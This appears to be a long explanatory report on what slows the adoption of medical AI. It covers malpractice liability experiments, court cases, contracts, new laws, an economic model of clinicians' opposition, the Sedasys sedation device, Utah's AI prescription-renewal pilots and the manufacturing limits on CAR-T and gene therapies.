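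Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. The table shows average ratings from the Americans and the German doctors. A higher rating means the decision seemed more reasonable, and so less likely to lead to liability.

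| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Liable under the 2019 analysis? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | Probably not | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | Probably | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Accepts | Probably | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects | Probably not | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

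(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

The legal analysis implies that a doctor who gives the unusual dose on the AI's advice should fare worse than one who rejects that advice. The American adults rated accepting the advice slightly higher than rejecting it in 2020 and saw no significant difference in 2023. German doctors thought it was as reasonable to accept the unusual advice as to accept the standard advice. All three groups in the table gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected an AI recommendation of standard care.

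These results weaken the claim that the law pushes doctors away from AI, but they don't refute it. Participants rated reasonableness rather than reaching a verdict, and they heard no expert witnesses. In a real trial, an expert could tell the jury that no competent oncologist would give five times the usual dose. Every participant read about the same cancer patient, and three of the researchers worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent check. The hospital already used the AI routinely in every version, so the experiments can't show whether a hospital would face fewer lawsuits if it had never bought the system.

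### The price of overruling an alarm

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Brown's Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which more than 1,300 members of the public considered two lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions with different information about AI, including one in which no AI was used.

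In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. That share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and almost three-quarters when the AI had found it but the radiologist had not. Participants were more forgiving of the radiologist if they knew how often the AI was wrong. Where both had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

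A radiologist could conclude from this that it is safer to work without AI. For a hospital, the total may matter more than the outcome of any single claim. Suppose its radiologists miss 20 bleeds a year without AI, a tenth of the misses lead to claims, and each claim it loses costs $1 million. With juries siding with the patient 56% of the time, the expected cost is:

20 × 0.10 × 0.56 × $1 million = $1.12 million

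Now suppose that AI cuts the misses to ten. The program had flagged four of them, and in the other six it missed the bleed too. Using the experiment's figures of roughly 75% and 50%:

(4 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.50) × 0.10 × $1 million = $600,000

The hospital's expected cost falls by nearly half, even though each overruled alarm is harder to defend. Even if the program had flagged every remaining bleed, it would need to prevent only about a quarter of the misses for the hospital to break even. All these figures except the jury percentages are invented, and most real claims settle before a jury hears them. But they show why the extra blame for overruling AI is a weak argument against buying a program that prevents many errors.

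How radiologists use the program also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment, published in March 2026, with 282 mock jurors and the same type of case. In one version, the AI flagged the scan, and the radiologist then read it once and saw no bleed. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice. AJMC (2026) points out that it is unknown whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the bleed.

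A hospital that has scans read twice saves less labour than it hoped. Radiologists can also protect themselves by deferring to the program and ordering another test whenever it flags a problem. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, warns that this causes patients anxiety and unnecessary follow-up, and raises health spending for everyone. Liability can therefore make AI more expensive to use without stopping anyone from buying it.

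### What courts have decided

In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) examined how judges treat software that hurts people by reviewing 803 court cases and studying 51 decisions about physical injuries. Few of the decisions involved AI, and some came from outside medicine. The medical cases fell into three groups.

Some lawsuits concerned software that manages care. In Lowe v. Cerner, a confusing screen in a drug-ordering system led doctors to believe that they had scheduled medication when they had not, and the court let the claim against the developer stand. Other lawsuits concerned software inside devices such as infusion pumps and surgical robots. Patients often lost these cases because they could not identify the flaw in the software's design, although they could show that the software had failed.

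The third group is closest to diagnostic AI, because the doctors had consulted software about a patient. In Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems (2023), a heart-screening program gave a "normal" result for a young adult whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The doctors accepted the result, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial on the argument that they should have questioned the output or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence left the final decision to the doctors.

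HeartWise fits the 2019 prediction that following software would not excuse substandard care. It also suggests that using software for confirmation has limits as a legal strategy, because a doctor who accepts a reassuring result without checking it can still face trial.

Fifty-one decisions are too few to establish how often patients win. Most malpractice claims end in private settlements, which leave no judicial opinion to study. Mello and Guha also found that judges did not distinguish AI from older software, so a ruling about a badly designed menu could govern a case about a neural network. More AI cases will probably come. In Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after the technology was introduced, the first over CT after eight years, and the first over MRI after four, according to figures in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

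Mello said in Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care* that she and Guha had found presentations with strong warnings about liability, though they had not found lawyers telling clients to avoid AI. She thought the warnings could lead hospitals to turn down tools that would help patients.

### Contracts and insurance

The hospital and the developer can agree in advance on who will pay. Developers typically disclaim liability in their user agreements, according to Straight Arrow News' *Move fast and heal things?* (2026). Such a clause may not bind an injured patient, who never signed it, but it can stop the hospital from recovering its losses from the developer. As HeartWise shows, the wording of a licence can also affect the patient's claim.

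Mello and Guha advise hospitals to bargain with developers over liability, because many developers are competing for their contracts and data. Their contracts can include indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover certain losses of the other. A sensible division would make the developer pay for errors in the model's output and the hospital pay for misuse or poor installation. A large hospital system can probably insist on these terms more easily than a rural clinic. A bankrupt developer couldn't cover the hospital's losses, so Mello and Guha suggest that contracts specify how much insurance the developer must carry.

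Digital Diagnostics goes further with IDx-DR, accepting liability for injuries that result from the program's diagnoses and carrying malpractice insurance to cover them. This makes sense for an autonomous product, since a family doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph can't check the result. Accepting liability also signals the company's confidence in the program's accuracy. But it did not lead to rapid adoption, and use of the program was flat in the Stanford data.

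A doctor's malpractice policy would ordinarily cover a negligent decision made with the help of AI, unless the insurer has excluded it. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Malpractice cover is usually separate, so these clauses don't leave a doctor uninsured. They could matter to a hospital that offers patients a chatbot and assumes its general policy covers the advice.

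Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, would rely less on such private arrangements. They propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, provided that hospitals can get the information they need about the AI. They reason that a model's accuracy can vary greatly between hospitals, and that the hospital is well placed to notice. An individual radiologist sees too few missed bleeds to tell whether the program is getting worse.

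### New laws in the United States and Europe

No federal law specifies who is liable when medical AI injures a patient. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm* reported in 2026 that doctors' and hospitals' organisations wanted manufacturers to bear more of the risk, but no federal change had advanced. Two Senate bills from 2025 take opposite approaches. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, as long as the developers disclose how their systems work and where they fail. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers.

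States have acted sooner, though mostly by regulating how clinicians use AI. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, and Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. But a California law that took effect in January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Under that law, the hospital and the developer in the brain-bleed case could still argue that they had taken reasonable care or that earlier treatment wouldn't have helped.

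The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claim is likely to be right but the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects they introduce through later updates.

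If an AI program misses a bleed on a scan in Munich, the patient could ask a court to order the developer to hand over its test results. In many American states, she would first have to persuade the judge that software is a product. Even in Germany, she could lose, because a program that misses a few bleeds may still be as safe as people are entitled to expect. National negligence law would continue to govern claims against the radiologist. The European Commission proposed a directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

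### When suppliers walked away

The best evidence that liability can hold back medical technology comes from implants. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and it filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant and had earned only a few thousand dollars from the business. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits. Galasso and Luo (2019) report in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that it won every case that went to trial, but that the process took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

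That is about $61,000 per lawsuit for a defendant that never lost at trial. The formula for expected liability leaves this out, because it counts only the damages after a loss. With legal costs included, it becomes:

chance of injury × chance of a claim × (chance of losing × damages + legal costs)

DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped in 1992, after lawsuits over silicone breast implants. No plausible price for five cents' worth of polymer would have covered the risk of such lawsuits. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers. Companies that made heart valves and pacemakers struggled to obtain materials, although the lawsuits were not about their products.

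Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. They left out jaw and breast implants so that safety problems with those products wouldn't distort the result. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell at American companies relative to foreign ones, which had easier access to other suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials was largely responsible. In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later.

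A company that sells a general-purpose language model to medical start-ups could find itself in DuPont's position. If a start-up's product injures patients and the start-up goes bankrupt, the patients' lawyers will look for a richer defendant. A model company that earns a few cents per consultation might forbid medical use. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, because the harms are hard to predict and many of the innovators are small. So far the largest companies have moved into medicine instead. Straight Arrow News reports that Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced health platforms in January 2026.

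### Liability as a reason to build safer tools

The implant lawsuits were unusual because they affected a supplier with no control over the product's design. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines lawsuits against manufacturers themselves, using data on 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant was about 40% less likely to submit a new product in the same category to the FDA. Submissions in other categories did not decline, and new products returned soon after the litigation ended. The companies' patenting did not slow.

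The devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer. Reports of problems with them were less likely to involve death or injury, and the companies filed more safety-related patents. Patients may therefore have been better off without some of the missing products.

Malpractice liability can even increase demand for new technology. Galasso and Luo cite their earlier finding that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to lawsuits. A hospital that has to pay for missed bleeds has a reason to buy software that finds them. In the example above, the software saved the hospital $520,000 a year in expected claims, and a law shielding radiologists from lawsuits would have removed that benefit. Liability may also make doctors and patients more willing to trust a tool, because somebody will have to pay if it fails.

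There is little sign that fear of lawsuits has kept good assistive AI tools out of hospitals. Mammography software and Epic's sepsis model both spread widely under ordinary malpractice law, although neither had good evidence behind it. Liability could still discourage cautious hospitals in ways that bills and court records don't show. But to establish that liability is an institutional friction, we would need an example of an effective tool that an otherwise willing hospital rejected for legal reasons, and neither the juror experiments nor the case review includes one.

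Liability is more likely to hold back autonomous AI, because the developer or the hospital has to bear risks that a radiologist and the radiologist's insurer would otherwise share. If a program that reads head scans on its own caused one successful $1 million claim for every 10,000 scans, liability alone would cost $100 per scan. Medicare's first national rate for a retinal examination by autonomous AI was about $45. A developer that couldn't cover the $100 would have to stay out of the market or keep a radiologist involved. That would slow adoption, but the $100 would compensate patients for real injuries, and a law that excused the developer from paying it would leave those patients to bear the cost.

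## When automation costs clinicians income

When a developer keeps a radiologist involved to share the liability for an AI program, it also preserves the radiologist's fee. The radiologist still earns that fee if the software only speeds up the report, but not if it writes the report by itself. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that they supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that interprets scans without a physician's confirmation, even if it only picked out normal scans. Fooken and colleagues, who cite those comments, published an economic model in November 2026 in which clinicians welcome AI at first but turn against it as it improves.

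### How the gain rises and then falls

The model concerns clinicians who earn a fee for each review, meaning one interpretation and written report. A single number, *q*, stands for AI capability. Reports vary in difficulty along a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. AI can assist with a report once *q* reaches that report's difficulty. To replace the report it needs a further margin of capability, because a clinician can catch an assistant's mistakes but nobody checks an autonomous program's. For each case that an insurer switches to care using AI, the clinicians' average gain is:

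s(q) = bΦ(q) − θeΦ(q − δ)

- Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so Φ(q) is the share of reports whose difficulty is below *q*.
- *b* is the saving when AI assists with a case, which the clinicians keep.
- θ is the margin on a review, which is the fee minus the value of the time it takes.
- *e* is the number of paid reviews per case that AI will eventually replace.
- δ is the extra capability that AI needs to go from assisting with a report to replacing it.

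In their worked example, Fooken and colleagues set *b* at 1/4, *e* at 1, δ at 1 and θ at 1/2, measuring money in units of the fee for a review. If the fee is $100, a review takes $50 of the clinician's time and leaves a $50 margin, and assistance saves $25.

| Capability, *q* | Reports AI can assist with | Reports AI can replace | Savings per case | Margin lost per case | Net gain per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
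| −1 | 16% | 2% | $3.97 | $1.14 | +$2.83 |
| −0.19 | 42% | 12% | $10.59 | $5.82 | +$4.77 |
| 0.69 | 75% | 38% | $18.84 | $18.84 | $0 |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | $24.43 | $42.07 | −$17.64 |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | $25 | $50 | −$25 |

The gain peaks where one more improvement adds as much in savings as it takes away in margin. In the example, that is at:

q = δ/2 + ln(b/θe)/δ = 0.5 + ln(0.5) ≈ −0.19

Beyond that point, each improvement costs clinicians more than it saves them, although they remain better off overall until *q* reaches 0.69. They turn against AI only if the margin they eventually lose, θe, is larger than the saving, *b*. If assistance saved $60 per case instead of $25, they would never oppose it. A bigger saving or a longer lag before autonomy delays the turning point, and a higher margin brings it forward. Radiologists will therefore probably support software that takes measurements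 on X-rays for longer than software that reports normal X-rays by itself.

The margin also depends on what else clinicians could do with their time. A clinician at the PHTI workshop complained that checking AI recommendations between visits took time from billable appointments, and said, "I hope we move beyond assistive AI." For someone in that position, θ may be negative, and autonomous AI would be a relief.

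### Too little AI, or too many reviews

Clinicians influence the insurers and public agencies that decide where AI may be used, for example by lobbying or sitting on advisory committees. In the model, the policymaker maximises the clinicians' gain plus λ times the value to patients, which is the worth of their better health minus what they pay for care through taxes and premiums. An independent body sets the number of reviews to whatever is best for patients. The policymaker then extends AI to more cases until the value to patients of the next case equals −s(q)/λ, where s(q) is the clinicians' gain from that case.

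Fooken and colleagues set λ at 3/4. At *q* = 2, the policymaker stops automating when the next case would still be worth $17.64 ÷ 0.75, or $23.52, to patients. With unlimited capability, that value rises to $33.33. Under their illustrative formula for patient value, the share of cases to automate that is best for patients rises from 47% at *q* = 0.69 to 52% at *q* = 2, but the share the policymaker chooses falls from 47% to 40%. The chosen share eventually recovers to 46%, when the best share is 62.5%. Better AI can therefore reduce use for a while and leave a wider gap between the two shares even after use recovers.

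A policymaker who also sets how many reviews must accompany AI can use them to compensate clinicians. The policymaker requires θ/(λc) more reviews per case than patients would choose to buy, where *c* measures how fast patients lose out as the number moves away from their ideal. With *c* at 4, that is one extra review for every six cases. Patients pay $16.67 per case for these extra reviews and get $11.11 of medical benefit, while clinicians gain $8.33. The extra income weakens clinicians' opposition, so under-use begins at *q* = 1.01 instead of 0.69. But in this example patients are worse off than when an independent body sets the number of reviews, because they pay for the extra ones in every case that uses AI.

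These results depend on strong assumptions: that fees stay fixed as AI improves, that everyone knows how good the AI is, and that clinicians continue to supply the service even when it lowers their income. They also assume that clinicians keep the savings on cases that AI handles alone, as a practice that owned the software might. If someone else keeps the savings, opposition starts at *q* = 0.07, when AI can replace 18% of reports rather than 38%. The widening gap can reverse if better AI spreads quickly to harder cases, where it is less able to work alone. If clinicians receive a salary or a fixed payment per case, an extra review earns them nothing, so their influence could lead to too few reviews.

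These results are theoretical, because Fooken and colleagues did not estimate any of the numbers from data. Nobody can place a real program on the scale for *q*. The model shows that lost income could be enough to turn supporters into opponents, but it can't show that this has happened. It predicts that doctors who earn a fee per review will oppose autonomous AI more than doctors on salaries, which can be tested. In 2020, the radiology societies gave a different reason for opposing autonomous AI, that its performance can vary between hospitals. The spread of mammography software, which left radiologists' fees intact, fits the model but also has simpler explanations.

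### Sedasys

Sedasys, a machine made by a division of Johnson & Johnson, directly threatened anaesthesiologists' income. It gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and upper endoscopies, in which a doctor passes a camera down the throat. Propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and its label limits its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. Sedasys allowed the doctor doing the procedure and a nurse to give it instead. The machine tracked the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and response to prompts, and reduced or stopped the drug at signs of trouble. It could cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 per procedure to between $150 and $200, according to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016). Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* put the potential American market at 15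 million procedures.

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes the main trial, which randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight sites to Sedasys or to the usual sedation, in which a nurse gave a different sedative and an opioid. The main measure combined how far and how long a patient's oxygen fell below a safe level. Among colonoscopy patients, the Sedasys group did much better on this measure. In that group, 5% had a low-oxygen episode, compared with 15% of the other group, and the average recovery time was 2.7 minutes instead of 6.3. Among upper endoscopy patients, the difference in oxygen could have been due to chance.

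Sedation went deeper than intended in 12 of the 496 Sedasys patients and 5 of the 504 others. The difference could be due to chance, and no Sedasys patient died or went to hospital as a result. But some patients stopped responding even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder, and the nurses had no training in general anaesthesia. No group in the trial received propofol from an anaesthetist, so the trial couldn't show that Sedasys matched the expensive service it was supposed to replace.

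An advisory panel voted 8–2 in May 2009 to recommend approving Sedasys with conditions. The FDA refused, and Johnson & Johnson appealed, as AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reported. The agency objected that deeper sedation had occurred and that nobody had tested whether the company's training would prepare staff to handle it. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had told the panel that safety data were lacking and that the device couldn't prevent or manage loss of consciousness. It welcomed the refusal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. European and Canadian regulators approved the device in May 2010.

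The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013, five years after the application, but with tight limits. It could be used only for light to moderate sedation in adults who were healthy or had mild disease. One team member had to be dedicated solely to managing the sedation, and an anaesthesia professional had to be on site in case of an emergency. The company could get the on-site requirement lifted through two further studies, with 866 and 7,430 patients, but a single confirmed failure to respond to an alarm in the smaller study could keep it in place.

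The anaesthesiologists' society responded by setting up a committee to review the restrictions and arranging to meet the company about supervision, training and the follow-up studies, according to *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System* in Becker's ASC. Johnson & Johnson withdrew the product in March 2016. Only a handful of facilities were using it, according to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*.

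Anaesthetists had a motive to block Sedasys, a cheaper competitor. In the model, *b* was zero for them because any savings went to others, so they stood to lose however capable the machine was. Becker's ASC's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* mentions "tremendous pushback" from them. The FDA's on-site rule also made each buyer depend on a member of the profession whose fees the machine was meant to replace.

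But the anaesthetists had failed to stop the approval, and the product had other problems. A clinic where nurses already gave the usual sedation had no anaesthetist's fee to save. Where an anaesthetist billed the insurer separately, a clinic doing 20 procedures a day would have taken on a new expense of $3,500 a day, at $175 per patient, to save insurers up to $40,000. The product was also recalled in May 2015, in the FDA's most serious class, after unapproved disinfecting methods had damaged the plastic of the control unit, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*. Johnson & Johnson was restructuring its device business at the time and said it wanted to concentrate on other products.

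Sedasys therefore only partly meets the test for institutional friction. The on-site rule is easy to identify, but the evidence of benefit was mostly about oxygen levels, and few hospitals seem to have wanted the machine. The rule was also a response to an event in the trial. Fooken and colleagues cite a study that found no evidence that deaths or complications increased after nurse anaesthetists no longer needed a physician's supervision. Those nurses had trained in anaesthesia, though, so the study can't show that the rule for Sedasys was unnecessary. Opposition probably hurt sales, but weak demand alone could explain the withdrawal.

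### The case for a human check

A clinician can have a financial interest in reviewing AI and still be right that the review protects patients. One argument for review is that the clinician knows things the AI doesn't. A commentator in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, while an online AI service can't. Some of this applies to doctors too, since they often renew prescriptions without seeing the patient.

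The value of a check depends on how often the AI makes a mistake and how often the clinician catches it. Suppose a doctor charges $10 to review each renewal and catches half of the harmful mistakes. If the AI makes a harmful mistake in one of every 50 renewals, patients and insurers pay $1,000 for each one the doctor catches. If it makes one in every 500, they pay $10,000, which is still cheap for preventing a stroke but expensive for preventing a mild side effect. A review requirement that was sensible when the AI was new can become wasteful as the AI improves, and determining when that happens requires data on its errors.

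A review can also be too superficial to catch errors. On November 24, 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a draft law that tries to define a "meaningful review". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a licensed clinician would have to evaluate the output for the particular patient before it takes effect, with the power to change or reject it. Spot checks wouldn't count, and neither would letting the AI go ahead unless someone objects, or giving a clinician too many outputs to judge properly. These conditions would make the review more useful but preserve most of its cost.

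### Prescriptions by AI in Utah

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI do work that normally requires a clinician's licence. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The system can't start patients on a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

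A patient pays Doctronic $4 and answers some questions to renew a prescription. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards, and then the AI works alone. Companies want to drop the review because it can cost more than the patient pays. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each request, the review costs $5.

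The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and wanted the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state answered that physicians were still checking every recommendation, as ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reported. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's health record, and compared the advantages with the limited information clinicians routinely use to renew prescriptions.

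Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but the state had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit.

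Use has been low. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. From January to September it received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Even if none of 600 renewals caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 200. Low demand also keeps physicians involved for longer, because each group of medicines must reach 250 requests before moving to the next phase. In August the pilot, the best-known American trial of autonomous prescribing, was still in its first phase, and the AI could not yet prescribe without a doctor's approval.

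Utah has nevertheless added more pilots. One, run by Legion Health, covers renewals of psychiatric drugs except antipsychotics and benzodiazepines, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The department says the AI must hand over to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October the state authorised AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the programme.

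### Bills on autonomous care

Utah's draft law would make the present arrangement permanent. AI that acts before a clinician's review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Hospitals couldn't require staff to use an AI tool as a condition of employment.

A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, would let states license companies to diagnose and prescribe through AI without a human supervising each case. A company would start with a two-year provisional licence, granted automatically if the state took more than 90 days to decide. For a full licence, its AI would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human clinician. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?*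 (2026). The automatic licence would prevent a hostile medical board from stalling an application, but it would let a company begin treating patients based on its own sworn statement.

In Congress, a bill by Representative David Schweikert would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. The House referred the bill to a committee in January 2025, as ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) reported. Each state could still refuse, so a company would have to persuade state legislatures one at a time. Under Senator Bill Cassidy's PATIENT AI Act, a discussion draft from October 2026, Medicare would try out payments for autonomous clinical AI. This would give developers a source of income that doesn't depend on a clinician's billable review.

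## Manufacturing and the market for AI-discovered treatments

A company that has finished an AI program can supply a thousand clinics for little more than it costs to supply one. But many of the largest hopes for medical AI are for new treatments it might help discover, and these have to be manufactured. Every dose of a drug and every bag of engineered cells needs materials, equipment, trained staff and a quality check. Suppliers can also cause delays, as implant makers found when chemical companies stopped selling to them for fear of lawsuits. Even a company with a working factory needs enough paying customers to survive.

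### From a recipe to a released batch

A laboratory can make a few grams of a new drug by any method that works. To sell the drug, a company needs a process that makes much larger amounts and gives the same product every time. During process development, its chemists and engineers choose the ingredients, temperatures, timings and purification steps.

Scale-up is difficult partly because large vessels are harder to cool. A tank that holds 1,000 times as much as a flask of the same shape has only 100 times the wall area, so each litre has a tenth of the cooling surface. A reaction that stayed cool in the flask may overheat in the tank and form new impurities.

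Good manufacturing practice is the set of rules that medicine factories must follow on buildings, equipment, ingredients, training and records. The rules concentrate on the process because tests of the finished product miss too much. A sterility test uses up the vial, so a factory can test only a sample. Suppose 1% of the vials in a batch are contaminated and the factory tests 20, a normal number for a large batch. The chance that all 20 are clean is:

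0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The factory would pass the contaminated batch about four times out of five.

Companies therefore have to validate the process itself. The FDA's 2011 guidance sets out three stages: the company designs the process, shows that the plant can run it reliably, and keeps monitoring it once the drug is on sale. For the second stage, companies have traditionally made three full-size batches in a row. A second factory has to repeat the work because its tanks, water, air and operators are different. Small changes in how cells grow can alter a biological product, so the company also has to compare the two plants' output. After a major change, it can't sell the new output in the United States until the FDA agrees, which usually takes months.

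A quality unit, separate from the production staff, must then release each batch after reviewing its records and checking the product's identity, strength and purity. The traditional sterility test takes 14 days because microbes need time to grow. A tablet factory can spread this work over a batch of a million tablets. When a company makes a treatment from a patient's own cells, each patient's treatment is a separate batch that needs its own release.

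Production problems can also interrupt a trial. Vertex (2026), an American drug company, reported in February that it had postponed the last doses in a trial of a cell therapy for type 1 diabetes while it investigated a manufacturing question. By August it was treating patients again.

### CAR-T therapy

CAR-T therapy turns a patient's own immune cells against a blood cancer. A hospital filters T cells from the patient's blood and sends them to a factory, which adds a gene that helps them recognise the cancer, then grows, tests and returns them for infusion. The review *Full speed ahead* puts the time from collection to infusion at three to five weeks, with a median of 31 days. The time varies by product. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, gives about 14 days for Yescarta and four to five weeks for Carvykti. It also cites an analysis in which each batch took more than 200 hours of labour.

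Fewer than 20% of eligible American patients receive CAR-T, according to the consultancy KPMG (2025). Miguel-Angel Perales, who runs the adult bone marrow transplant service at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, gave a similar estimate in an interview with Targeted Oncology (2025).

A shortage of manufacturing slots was once the main obstacle for some of these patients. In 2022 Taxiarchis Kourelis of the Mayo Clinic and colleagues surveyed American hospitals about Abecma, the first CAR-T product for multiple myeloma. A typical hospital had 20 patients waiting and received about one slot a month. Around a quarter of the patients on the lists died or entered hospice care.

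Capacity has since grown a great deal. The makers of Carvykti, a rival myeloma treatment, can now produce 10,000 doses a year and plan to reach 20,000, according to the investor site Alpha Spread. Just over 10,000 patients had received it since its approval in 2022, so the makers can now produce about as many doses in a year as they had supplied until then.

Failed batches explain little of the remaining gap. IntuitionLabs reports that manufacturing failure prevents 4–7% of patients from receiving their own product. If 20 of every 100 eligible patients get the treatment, eliminating those failures would raise the number to about 21. Slow production does more harm, because an aggressive lymphoma can make a patient too ill for treatment within a month. Nobody has measured how many of the 80 untreated patients miss treatment for this reason.

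Many patients eligible for CAR-T never have their cells collected. pharmaphorum's *CAR-T has a geography problem* cites research showing that distance from a treatment centre is one of the strongest predictors of whether a patient receives the therapy. Access also depends on whether the patient's oncologist knows about the programme and has a hospital to refer to. KPMG also reports a shortage of cell-collection facilities. Hospitals have a financial reason to limit their programmes, because Medicare's base payment for a CAR-T stay was about $270,000 in fiscal 2025, while Carvykti alone listed for $465,000 at its launch. Extra payments for unusually expensive stays cover only part of the difference.

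Production therefore probably accounts for less than half of today's gap, though it caused much of the delay for myeloma patients in 2021 and 2022. In June 2025 the FDA dropped its requirement that hospitals be specially certified, which should ease the shortage of centres. The Pharma Letter's *Closing the CAR T access gap* describes an initiative that aims to double the share of eligible patients treated by 2030, mainly by recognising and referring patients earlier.

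### Gene therapy for sickle cell disease

In December 2023 the FDA approved two gene therapies for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. Vertex's Casgevy lists for $2.2 million, and Lyfgenia, from Genetix (formerly bluebird bio), lists for $3.1 million. Both companies make the treatment by altering the patient's own blood stem cells. In Casgevy's main trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

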